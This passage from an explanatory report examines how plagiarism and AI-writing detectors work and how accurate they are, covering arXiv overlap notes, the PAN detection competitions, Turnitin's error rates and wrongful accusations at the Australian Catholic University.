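| Author's own papers | about 35 sentences | 51,060 (40%) | 14,020 (11%) |
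| Others' papers, cited | about 7 sentences | 11,860 (9%) | 1,600 (1.3%) |
| Others' papers, uncited | about 7 sentences | 1,010 (0.8%) | 210 (0.2%) |

They conclude that text reuse is uncommon and that a minority of serial offenders do most of it. The figures support this for text taken from other people. The claim is less convincing for authors' own text, since 40% of authors passed the 4% mark, and anyone with fewer than 25 papers passes it with a single flagged paper.

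The inferred baseline allows authors to reuse a fair amount of their own work but much less of other people's. It is also looser than the written rules. The American Physical Society forbids authors to reuse text without attribution, even their own, but journals still published many of the papers in question.

A threshold needs such a baseline because the size of an overlap doesn't show whether it is unusual. Thirty-five shared sentences are ordinary between a thesis and its author's earlier article, but very rare between papers by unconnected authors. arXiv also had to answer authors who objected that everybody reuses text. In Cornell's own account of the study, Steele (2014) gives this as one of the reasons for doing the study.

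An accusation of plagiarism can mislead if it doesn't say how common copying is. In April 2022, Carlini showed in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* that a survey paper with about 100 authors contained passages copied from at least a dozen other papers. The evidence was sound because Carlini had searched for runs of at least ten words that appeared in exactly one earlier paper, which excludes stock phrases. Four days later, as the post spread, Carlini added that roughly 1% of accepted papers contained a larger share of copied text, and regretted not including that context from the start.

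A later count by Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2023), *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, covers more fields. They found 91 million reused passages in 4.2 million papers and consider the vast majority of the passages legitimate. Ninety per cent of the passages each made up no more than 1% of a paper, and most were in the last 5% of the paper, where authors put acknowledgements and copyright notices. *NLP4NLP+5*, a study of research on speech and language processing, found 13,068 cases of reuse, and in about 97% of them authors were reusing their own text.

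These figures describe what authors do, which may not be what they should do. If copying became common in a field, a threshold based on that field's habits would rise with it. A single threshold for everyone also affects some groups more than others. At 20% reused text, Citron and Ginsparg's software flagged under 5% of submissions from the United States and Britain, but more than 15% from a group of countries in many of which English is not widely spoken. They suggest this partly reflects differences in training and a fear of garbling a sentence by rewriting it in a foreign language. For chatbots, the comparable baseline would be the amount of copied text in ordinary answers, which is the subject of the count from ChatGPT logs covered below.

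### A label instead of a rejection

arXiv originally planned a private warning. Physics Today (2007) printed a mock-up that showed authors the matching passages side by side and left them free to submit anyway. The system that began in 2011 is public. It adds an "admin note" to the comments in the paper's listing, where every reader can see it, and identifies the earlier paper. By 2014, about 250 submissions a month received one, just over 3% of the total.

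arXiv's current policy sets a high threshold. Papers by different authors must have several consecutive sentences in common, and papers with a common author need a larger overlap. If authors identify their paper as a review, thesis, conference paper or book chapter, arXiv doesn't add a note about the articles it draws on. Authors can also avoid a note by declaring an overlap with their own earlier work. According to the policy, a note does not imply misconduct, although arXiv may reject or withdraw a paper that uses someone else's text without attribution. It was still adding notes in November 2025.

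A label leaves the paper available and lets readers compare it with the source. If the label is wrong, the author may lose some readers' trust, but a wrong rejection keeps the work from readers altogether. The Scientist's *Journals’ Plagiarism Detectors May Flag Papers in Error* reports on a researcher whose submission a journal's software rejected after it matched the methods, references and authors' affiliations. (GitHub Copilot's filter for public code, covered below, can also label a match instead of blocking it.)

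Citron and Ginsparg describe no human check before a note appears. They call their safeguards against false positives reliable but give no error rate, and they list several ways the software has gone wrong. Two former co-authors may each reuse a paragraph from their joint paper in later papers that have no author in common. Two papers may also draw on the same outside source. An author may also reuse a passage from their own article, which is not on arXiv, after someone else has copied it into a paper that is. The real author then looks like the copier, as Jane did in Turnitin's example.

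Authors who think a note is wrong can appeal to the moderators with a detailed explanation. In 2014, this explanation was hard to write because arXiv did not tell authors which passages matched, even if they asked. Readers also had to find the passages themselves. MOSS, by contrast, highlights the matching code for the instructor.

arXiv does involve people when the software may delay a paper. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) describes a separate machine-learning system that holds doubtful submissions until a human moderator has looked at them. Papers that no filter flags go online automatically, according to *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of arXiv's filters, so the moderators can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

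According to arXiv, the notes may also indicate quality, because papers with more reused text tend to receive fewer citations. Citron and Ginsparg found a correlation of −0.74 in a subset of 116,490 papers, but they calculated it from the median number of citations at each level of reuse. Individual papers varied widely around those medians, so a note is weak evidence about the quality of any one paper.

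arXiv treats obvious carelessness much more harshly than overlapping text. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, it announced in May 2026 that it would ban authors whose papers contain unmistakable signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user. A moderator can confirm in minutes that a reference is invented, but deciding whether an overlap is improper often requires knowing how the authors worked.

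Some authors ignore the overlap notes and even leave them in place when they upload a new version. Others protest that there can't be any overlap, or that the copied words don't matter because the ideas are new. A third group keeps revising the paper until the overlap falls below the threshold and the note disappears.

The revisions may improve the writing, but they also let an author test how little rewording is enough to avoid a match. If an author changes every seventh word, no shared run is longer than six words, and arXiv's software finds nothing to match. In 2007, Ginsparg wondered whether screening would change authors' behaviour or only teach them to change more words. Citron and Ginsparg proposed repeating their analysis after some years to find out. They also said the notes might do harm by making heavy reuse look normal.

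The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a more recent form of reuse. A series of articles on several preprint servers appear to be AI-rephrased copies of real papers, posted under the names of authors who don't exist. The researchers who found them believe the purpose was to inflate citation counts.

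## Detecting paraphrased copies: the PAN competitions

arXiv's software and most commercial systems look for shared runs of words, so they find little in a passage that someone has reworded throughout. Researchers have tried many other ways to match text, and the PAN competitions let them compare these on the same material. PAN is a workshop series on the forensic analysis of text that has set 82 shared tasks since 2007, according to Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*. For the plagiarism tasks, the organisers plant disguised copies in documents, record exactly where they are, and invite teams to run their detectors on the result. These tasks ran from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2025, with language models doing the disguising.

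### Two stages and one score

PAN tests the two stages of a detector separately. In source retrieval, the detector receives a suspicious document and a large corpus, and must find the documents the text draws on. In text alignment, it receives the suspicious document and one possible source, and must mark the passages that correspond. A missing source therefore can't explain a poor alignment result, though it often could explain a poor result in tests of commercial systems.

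For the 2014 competition, Alvi, Stevenson and Clough (*Hashing and merging heuristics for text reuse detection*, 2014) aligned passages using the steps described earlier for text-matching software, with short runs of characters as seeds. Potthast, Hagen and colleagues (*Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, 2014) evaluated 17 detectors that year. Teams submitted software instead of results, so the organisers could also run it on data from other years.

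The main score for alignment is called plagdet:

plagdet = F1 / log2(1 + granularity)

Precision is the share of the marked text that the organisers had planted, and recall is the share of the planted text that the detector marked. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Granularity is the average number of separate detections per planted passage that the detector finds, and its ideal value is 1.

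Suppose the organisers plant a passage of 1,000 characters, and a detector marks 800 of them along with 200 characters outside the passage. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the detector reports the passage as one block, the divisor is log2(2) = 1 and plagdet is 0.8. If it reports three separate pieces, the divisor is log2(4) = 2 and plagdet falls to 0.4.

The penalty discourages reporting one case several times, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A detector can get a plagdet of 0.5 by marking every copied character but reporting the case in three pieces, or by marking only a third of the copied characters in one piece.

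### Four kinds of disguise

The older alignment tasks included undisguised copies, copies with random edits, copies translated into another language and back, and summaries. According to *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), detectors in the earlier competitions did well on verbatim copies but continued to have difficulty with heavily disguised ones.

Translating a passage into another language and back changes many words but largely keeps the order of the content, so a detector can still align the two texts sentence by sentence. Random edits may keep many of the words but shuffle their order. A summary drops most of the source and may combine several distant passages in one sentence, which leaves no sequence of matching sentences to extend. *A Hybrid Architecture For Plagiarism Detection* (2014) therefore uses a separate component for reordered and summarised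 text. That component first looks for a region of the suspicious document related to the source, then checks whether the region corresponds to all of the source or only part of it.

Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, reran a simple detector from 2012 that detects only overlapping n-grams. On the 2012 data, it had 93% precision but only 24% recall. More elaborate methods did much better on the older tasks, and most of the 2014 entries reached a plagdet above 0.8.

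### Passages rewritten by language models

For the 2025 task, the organisers paired 100,000 arXiv papers with the papers closest to them in subject. In 75% of the pairs, they replaced between 20% and 100% of the second paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the first that one of three open language models had paraphrased. They left 5% of the pairs untouched. In the remaining 20%, a model paraphrased some of the second paper's own paragraphs. A detector should ignore these "altered" paragraphs, because they contain AI-written text but nothing copied from the first paper. The final data set had 78,038 pairs, and the organisers kept 7,904 of them for the test.

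Most of the methods compared embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector measures how similar two lists are, using cosine similarity, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Four teams entered, and the organisers added the 2012 detector and three embedding models of their own. The table shows results on the new data and the 2012 data. Every planted passage counts equally, whatever its length.

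| Method | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Plagdet, 2025 | Recall, 2012 | Precision, 2012 | Plagdet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap (2012 detector) | 5% | 54% | 0.06 | 24% | 93% | 0.22 |
| Word-overlap filter, then trained classifier (jrluo) | 10% | 53% | 0.14 | 10% | 97% | 0.08 |
| Several sentence-similarity measures (chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui) | 32% | 51% | 0.34 | 2% | 8% | 0.02 |
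| Averaged word embeddings (yukino) | 46% | 45% | 0.45 | not run | not run | not run |
| Sentence embeddings (foshan-university) | 56% | 21% | 0.31 | 4% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Paragraph embeddings, Llama | 40% | 14% | 0.21 | 19% | 2% | 0.01 |
| Paragraph embeddings, Qwen2 | 54% | 18% | 0.26 | 38% | 2% | 0.01 |
| Paragraph embeddings, Linq | 83% | 45% | 0.53 | 42% | 44% | 0.14 |

N-gram overlap found almost none of the paraphrased text. Linq, an embedding model built for search, found 83% of it, but more than half of the text it marked was not copied. The jrluo team used a classifier trained to recognise copied sentence pairs, but first discarded pairs with few words in common. The organisers suspect this filter caused the team's low recall, which would mean that most of the paraphrases never reached the classifier.

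About 70% of the test pairs contained plagiarism. A university or publisher would find it in a much smaller share of documents, so precision would probably be lower there.

None of the new methods did well on the 2012 data, though their scores fell for different reasons. Linq's plagdet dropped from 0.53 to 0.14, mostly because its granularity rose from 1.15 to 7.99. Its precision hardly changed, and its recall halved. The organisers had set Linq up to compare whole paragraphs, which did not suit the older data. The foshan-university and chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui entries found almost nothing. Both teams had set their thresholds on the 2025 training data, and those thresholds may not have suited the 2012 data.

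### Similar meaning or a shared subject

N-gram matching misses the earlier paraphrase of the flood sentence, "Spring floods struck twice in 1931, driving most people from the low-lying streets to higher ground." Its embedding should be close to the original's, because both sentences describe the same events.

Suppose another student consults the parish records and writes, "After two floods in spring 1931, most residents of the lower town resettled on the hill." This student copied nothing, but the embedding should place this sentence close to the original too. Two people who describe the same flood independently will agree on the facts but are very unlikely to choose the same twelve words in a row. A long shared run of words is therefore evidence of copying in itself, whereas similar meaning may only show that both texts are about the same thing. Embeddings find paraphrases because they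 ignore most of the wording, but this also discards the best evidence that one text came from the other.

Raising the threshold helps only if copies are closer to their source than independent texts are. In the 2025 data they often weren't, at least for the weaker models. The Llama baseline marked altered paragraphs about twice as often as plagiarised ones, and Qwen2 also marked the altered ones more often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to the choice of papers, since each pair was already close in subject before anyone planted a copy. Real detectors face a similar difficulty because the retrieval stage selects the documents that most resemble the suspicious text. The teams' own entries did better, marking altered paragraphs less often than plagiarised ones by up to about 20 percentage points.

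### Measuring how much a source helps

The method that Guo and colleagues published in August 2026 tries to separate copying from a shared subject by asking how much a candidate source helps a language model to predict the suspicious text. It relies on the link between prediction and compression. A text to which a model assigns probability p can be compressed to about −log2(p) bits, so predictable text takes up less space. The method computes this length twice, once for the suspicious text alone and once with the candidate source placed before it. The difference is the gain:

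gain = log2(probability of the text given the source / probability of the text alone)

If the model gives a word a probability of 1/8 without the source and 1/2 with it, the number of bits needed to encode the word falls from 3 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. The detector averages the gains over the whole document, or over the words with the largest gains, and flags the pair if the average exceeds a threshold. An unusual figure or an unexpected step in an argument adds more to the average than common knowledge about the subject, which adds little because the model could predict it without the source.

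To check that the gain depends on reused material, the researchers took 300 plagiarised documents and replaced more and more of the source text with unrelated news text. The gain on plagiarised passages shrank steadily as more source text was replaced, while the gain on newly written passages stayed close to zero. The pattern was the same for three different language models.

They then tested the method on 6,791 pairs from the 2025 PAN data, about 70% of which contained plagiarism. The detector only had to decide whether one document had reused material from the other, not mark the reused passages.

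| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-gram overlap | 96% | 39% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Linq embeddings | 95% | 66% | 77% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | 100% | nearly 100% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Compression gain | 97% | 20% | 92% | 0.94 |

N-gram overlap does far better here than in the alignment task, and even beats the embeddings. The likely reason is that surviving terms and phrases add up over a whole paper, even if no single passage has enough of them to count as a match. The third row shows how little F1 means when most pairs are plagiarised, because a detector can score 0.83 by flagging nearly everything. (Llama 3 8B is also a small, old model, so its failure says little about current ones.)

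The gain method had the lowest false positive rate, but it still flagged one in five of the pairs that contained no plagiarism. If only 1% of the pairs contained plagiarism, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

Guo and colleagues also ran detectors with new thresholds on 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event. A standard word-based score flagged 71% of the pairs and the average gain flagged 63%, so averaging the gain does not solve the problem of shared subject matter. A version that also uses how the gains are spread over the text flagged only two pairs, or 0.125%.

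That figure is less impressive than it looks. On the scientific papers, the same version had a recall of 83%, and its reported precision implies that it flagged about 41% of the innocent pairs. All the plagiarised pairs in its training data were scientific papers, while 80% of the innocent pairs were news articles, so it may partly have learned to tell news from science. Nobody had checked whether the news articles borrowed from one another, so some of the pairs that the other methods flagged may have been real reuse.

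### Articles assembled from several sources

The PAN organisers, Bevendorff and colleagues, call the 2025 task unrealistic, because plagiarists rarely insert foreign paragraphs into a finished paper, and relatively easy for simple embedding methods. They also argue that marking the exact boundaries of a copied passage matters less when the whole text has been reworded. The 2026 task therefore returned to source retrieval. Language models combined two to four related arXiv papers into a new article, and the detectors had to find those papers in a corpus of 100,000.

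Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* that six teams submitted 26 runs. The organisers measured what share of the true sources appeared in the first ten results. The share was 58% for BM25, a long-established search formula, and 45% for Linq embeddings. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The organisers think it did well because physics and computer science papers are full of specific terms that survive heavy paraphrasing. BM25 also doesn't need these terms to appear next to each other, unlike the n-gram detector that failed in 2025.

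The winning team, JLP, found 85% of the sources in the first ten results and 96% in the first hundred. It searched for each sentence of the suspicious article separately, using both BM25 and embeddings, then combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than any longer passage, perhaps because one sentence is more likely to draw on a single source.

Splitting the text also changes how word matching and embeddings compare. When Guo and colleagues used Linq to compare single sentences with sections of the candidate papers, Linq alone found 84% of the sources. Its poor result in the organisers' test therefore came largely from reducing each long article to a single embedding. Adding the compression method to their best search raised the share of sources found from 86% to 90%. That method runs a language model on every pair of documents it compares, so they applied it only to the 1,000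 most promising candidates for each article.

The 2026 results probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice. The organisers used language models to select the 200 test articles, favouring those that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, no method found any source for one article, which discussed digital tools for mental health while its supposed sources were about video production and image recognition. The model that wrote the article had apparently made up the content, so it may not have been plagiarism.

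A second set of 543 articles was not selected this way. On this set, BM25 found 55% of the sources and the best entry found 80%; JLP did not take part. The organisers did not use this set for the main ranking because they could not be sure that every article still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism.

The organizers had also announced that the test would include authentic documents, for which a detector should report no source in the corpus. The final test included no such documents, so it did not measure a false positive rate. A university would need to know how often a detector flags honest papers on well-studied subjects, because a search always returns some closest match.

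### Recognising machine paraphrase without a source

Another approach looks for signs that a machine has reworded the text, without comparing it to a source. Wahle and colleagues, who ran the Turnitin and PlagScan tests described above, also trained classifiers on text from SpinBot, one of the word-swapping tools. The best classifier scored over 99% on new text from SpinBot, but only 63% to 76% on text from SpinnerChief at its default setting. Several others did no better than guessing. The classifiers had learned patterns specific to SpinBot, much as some 2025 PAN entries worked only on data like their training data.

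Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, repeated the exercise with language models and a larger group of people. They showed 50 participants single passages and asked whether each was original or machine-paraphrased. Participants were right 82% of the time for SpinnerChief's text, 56% for text from the language model T5, and 53% for GPT-3's, where guessing would give 50%. They saw each passage without its suspected source, so the result doesn't show how well readers would do if they could compare the two.

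PlagScan did no better on the GPT-3 paraphrases. The researchers counted a passage as detected if PlagScan matched more than half of it, and its F1 was between 49% and 50%, about the same as random guessing. GPT-3 itself was the best detector, with an F1 of 64% to 67%. These results are several years old. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints both studies, describes GPT-3 as rudimentary by today's standards.

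Even a perfect detector of machine paraphrase would not reliably detect plagiarism. It would flag an original paragraph that a researcher had polished with a chatbot, which many journals and conferences now allow, and it would miss a copy that a person had reworded by hand. It also would not identify a source, so whoever reviews the flag would have no second text to compare.

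## AI-writing detectors in plagiarism software

In April 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Turnitin added a classifier to its plagiarism reports that estimates how much of a paper was written by AI. By June 2024 the classifier had processed more than 250 million papers, according to a Turnitin white paper (2024).

### A score without a source

Language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. A common measure of this predictability is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives the tokens of a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. Low perplexity suggests that a machine may have written the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, the variation in features such as sentence length.

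Turnitin's classifier has no explicit rule for either. It learns its own patterns from academic writing by people and from AI text that the company generated to resemble it. The version in the white paper scores a window of about five to ten sentences from 0 to 1, then moves forward one sentence and repeats. Each sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of all the windows that contain it, and the sentence counts as AI-written if that average exceeds a threshold. The document's score is the percentage of sentences counted as AI-written. An update in October 2026 changed how the model handles the points where human and AI text meet, but the document score is still a percentage of sentences.

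The AI score looks much like a similarity score and appears in the same report, but the two are independent. A reader can usually open the documents behind a similarity score, but an AI score of 40% means only that the classifier labeled 40% of the sentences as typical of AI. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* notes that users cannot click through to a side-by-side comparison. According to Turnitin's current help page, the company cannot always give a reason for a flag because many learned patterns combine to produce it.

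A reviewer who opens a false text match can see that the passage is a correct quotation or a stock phrase, and dismiss it. With a false AI flag, the reviewer has only the student's text to examine. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* concludes that a student accused on the basis of an AI flag alone would have no possible defence.

### Turnitin's published error rates

Turnitin (2023) put its false positive rate at less than 1% per document, after a test on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. The figure comes with conditions. A paper counts as flagged only if its score is over 20%, because the company found more false positives at lower scores. It first marked those scores with an asterisk, and since July 2024 it has hidden them. A paper must also contain at least 300 words of prose, up from 150 at launch. (A bug in December 2023 let shorter papers through for nine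 days, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*.)

The white paper gives more exact figures for the first two versions of the classifier. The false positive rates come from 719,877 student papers written before 2019.

| | April 2023 version | December 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers flagged | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| Human-written sentences flagged | 0.42% | 0.33% |
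| AI or part-AI papers caught | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| AI papers caught after AI paraphrasing | 51.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 papers caught | 39.7% | 76.8% |

The last row shows how heavily a classifier depends on its training data. The first version mainly recognised text from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and missed most text from its successor.

In 2023 the company also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which is roughly ten times the figure in the table but measures something different. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* defines it as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which corresponds to a precision of 96%. This rate depends on how much AI text the test documents contained, since every highlighted sentence is wrong in a paper that a student wrote without AI. More than half of the wrongly highlighted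 sentences were right next to real AI writing.

The document rate invites the base-rate fallacy, since a rate below 1% does not mean that 99 in 100 flags are right.

### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (August 2023) applied the 1% false-positive rate to the university's own submissions. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so the tool could have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as AI-written. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than 24 hours' notice, had at first offered no way to disable it, and had not explained how it worked. The university cited reports of bias against non-native English writers and doubted that detection could keep up with better models.

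Vanderbilt's multiplication is sound because people must have written nearly all of those papers, as ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. But 1% was Turnitin's upper limit for the false positive rate, and the white paper's rate of 0.70% gives 525 wrongly flagged papers. Vanderbilt also did not estimate how many papers would be correctly flagged. The table gives estimates based on the precision formula, assuming 75,000 papers, a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%.

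| | 1% AI-written | 3.5% AI-written | 10% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written papers flagged | 675 | about 2,360 | 6,750 |
| Human-written papers flagged | about 740 | about 720 | 675 |
| Precision | 48% | 77% | 91% |

The rates of 3.5% and 10% are close to Turnitin's figures at the time. Of the 38.5 million submissions it had processed by mid-May 2023, 3.5% scored at least 80% and 9.6% scored over 20%. These figures include errors and assignments where teachers allowed AI, so they are only a rough guide to the base rate.

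If the classifier flags 9.6% of all papers and wrongly flags at most 1% of the human-written ones, then at most about one flag in ten is wrong, however many students use AI. If the false positive rate were 4%, up to about four in ten could be wrong. The precision therefore depends on whether the 1% rate holds outside Turnitin's own tests, and the company wrote in the same update that real-world use was producing different results from its laboratory.

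### The early independent tests

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence against AI detectors. The study tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. At least one detector flagged each of 89 TOEFL essays, so an instructor who tried all seven could have found support for accusing almost any of these students.

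The two groups differed in age and task as well as in language, so the gap alone doesn't show that language caused it. A second experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors were flagging plain, predictable wording, which language learners use more often. Students could use the same method to cheat. When ChatGPT was asked to make its own admissions essays more literary, the detection rate fell from up to 100% to at most 13%.

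These results are weak evidence about Turnitin's classifier, which was not among the seven detectors tested. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small. Turnitin replied that the TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words, too short for its tool. It then tested its classifier on native and non-native writers and found no significant difference between the groups for texts of at least 300 words, though both had false positive rates slightly above 1%. Between 150 and 300 words, the gap was larger and the rates were significantly above 1%. The tool's minimum length therefore excludes the texts where the problem is worst. Most of the non-native texts were short writing exercises, because Turnitin could not find comparable public collections of university essays.

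*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, compared fourteen tools, including Turnitin's, in spring 2023. Nine researchers each wrote or generated six texts, one for each category, so they knew the origin of all 54. The table counts only confident, correct verdicts and combines the two categories of unaltered ChatGPT text.

| Text | Average of fourteen tools | Turnitin |
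|---|---|---|
| Human-written in English | 94% | 9 of 9 |
| Human-written, then machine-translated into English | 69% | 9 of 9 |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 66% | 17 of 18 |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 4 of 9 |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by software | 15% | 2 of 9 |

Turnitin had the best overall result and wrongly flagged none of the 18 human-written texts. Its white paper cites this result to support its low error rate. But a tool with a 15% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of passing 18 texts without an error, so the test can't confirm a rate below 1%. The test was large enough to expose a very high false positive rate, such as that of GPTZero, a popular detector that wrongly flagged 9 of the 18 texts, six of them translations.

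OpenAI's own detector did no better. The company launched the free classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy" (OpenAI, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). The classifier had caught 26% of AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, according to The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

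### Where error rates stand now

Detectors have improved much since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four language models. The passages were news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%.

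The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to escape detection. The table gives the range across genres and, for AI text, across models. The first two columns use thresholds tuned on the test passages, which makes all three detectors look slightly better than they are.

| | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages missed after StealthGPT |
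|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |

Rewriting still defeats some detectors, though no longer all of them. False positive rates were highest on the short reviews, reaching 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero on passages under 50 words.

A stricter threshold does not always reduce false positives, because a detector can give human writing a very high score. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the human passages it misclassified had scores near the top of the scale. When Jabarian and Imas required a rate of at most 0.5%, GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

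The study did not include Turnitin, student essays or a separate group of non-native writers. The human passages also came from public collections, so the detectors' developers may have trained on some of them, which would make the measured false positive rates too low.

Later work fills some of these gaps. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on real application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Also counting "mixed" raised Pangram's rate considerably. Counting "mixed" and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. The choice of labels matters because many students now use AI for only part of a paper, and most detectors have difficulty with such texts.

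Style also affects the scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic texts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. The author and content stayed the same, but some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one. The shift was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. This shows that some detectors respond to editing as well as to whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but it doesn't show how many honest writers they would flag.

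All the low false positive rates come from old texts, because researchers can be sure that no chatbot wrote them, which they can't be for recent writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic texts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Some of these writers probably had help from AI. Pangram made fewer false accusations than GPTZero on the older passages, so at least some of its additional flags here may be correct. But the study can't separate real AI use from false positives, and a university reviewing its own flags has the same problem.

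### The defenders' case and the base rate

Defenders of the detectors can fairly say that much of the 2023 evidence concerns short texts and obsolete tools. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers, and recommends training and shared rules over bans. Turnitin's white paper reports false positive rates of 0.86% for non-native writers and 0.87% for native ones, on about 9,000 texts. The company told Luckhurst, in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, that it accepts missing some AI text to protect honest students. It estimates that a paper that scores 50% may contain as much as 65% AI writing.

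Lower error rates improve the precision in the Vanderbilt calculation. With a false positive rate of 0.51% and the same recall, precision rises from 48% to 64% if 1% of papers are AI-written, and from 91% to 95% if 10% are. Pangram had no false positives on 1,992 passages, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.15%. Even at that rate, precision would be 86% if 1% of papers were AI-written. For long texts written entirely by AI, the base rate is therefore no longer a strong objection to the best detectors, especially now that AI use is common.

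A detector's average false-positive rate can be low even if the rate for one group is much higher. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest papers from a tenth of the students and 0.5% from everyone else. The average is 0.95%, within Turnitin's limit. If 3.5% of the papers in each group are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, 87% of the flags are right for the majority but only 39% for the smaller group. Turnitin's test makes such a gap between native and non-native writers unlikely for long texts, but it does not rule out a gap between subjects or writing styles.

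Small rates also add up, because students submit many papers. At 0.51% per paper, a student who writes 40 papers without AI has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since people tend to keep their style, so fewer students receive false flags but some of them receive several. In the study of admissions essays, the false-flag rate was also higher per applicant than per essay.

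Even when a detector has high precision, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student, to decide which flags are wrong.

A careful reader may provide some of that evidence. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five people who often write with AI to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, which was better than most of the detectors in the study, even when software had paraphrased or humanized the AI text. They did far better than the participants in Wahle and colleagues' experiment, a broader group who saw only single passages. The five experts also explained their decisions, citing particular words and subtler features of the text. A student could respond to these specific points, even though they don't identify a source.

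## How markers and misconduct panels use the scores

### The Australian Catholic University

In 2024, the Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct. About 90% of them concerned AI, according to internal documents that ABC News saw. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes what happened to several students whom the university eventually cleared.

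A final-year nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A Turnitin report marked 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, ACU sent the same essay without the highlighting. Students largely had to clear themselves. ACU's integrity officers asked for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories, and the paramedic student handed over dozens of pages.

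ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals in 2024, and immediately dismissed any that rested on Turnitin's AI detector alone. But emails and documents that ABC News obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Broadley also said that investigations had sometimes been too slow, that ACU regretted the effect on some students, and that it no longer asked for search histories.

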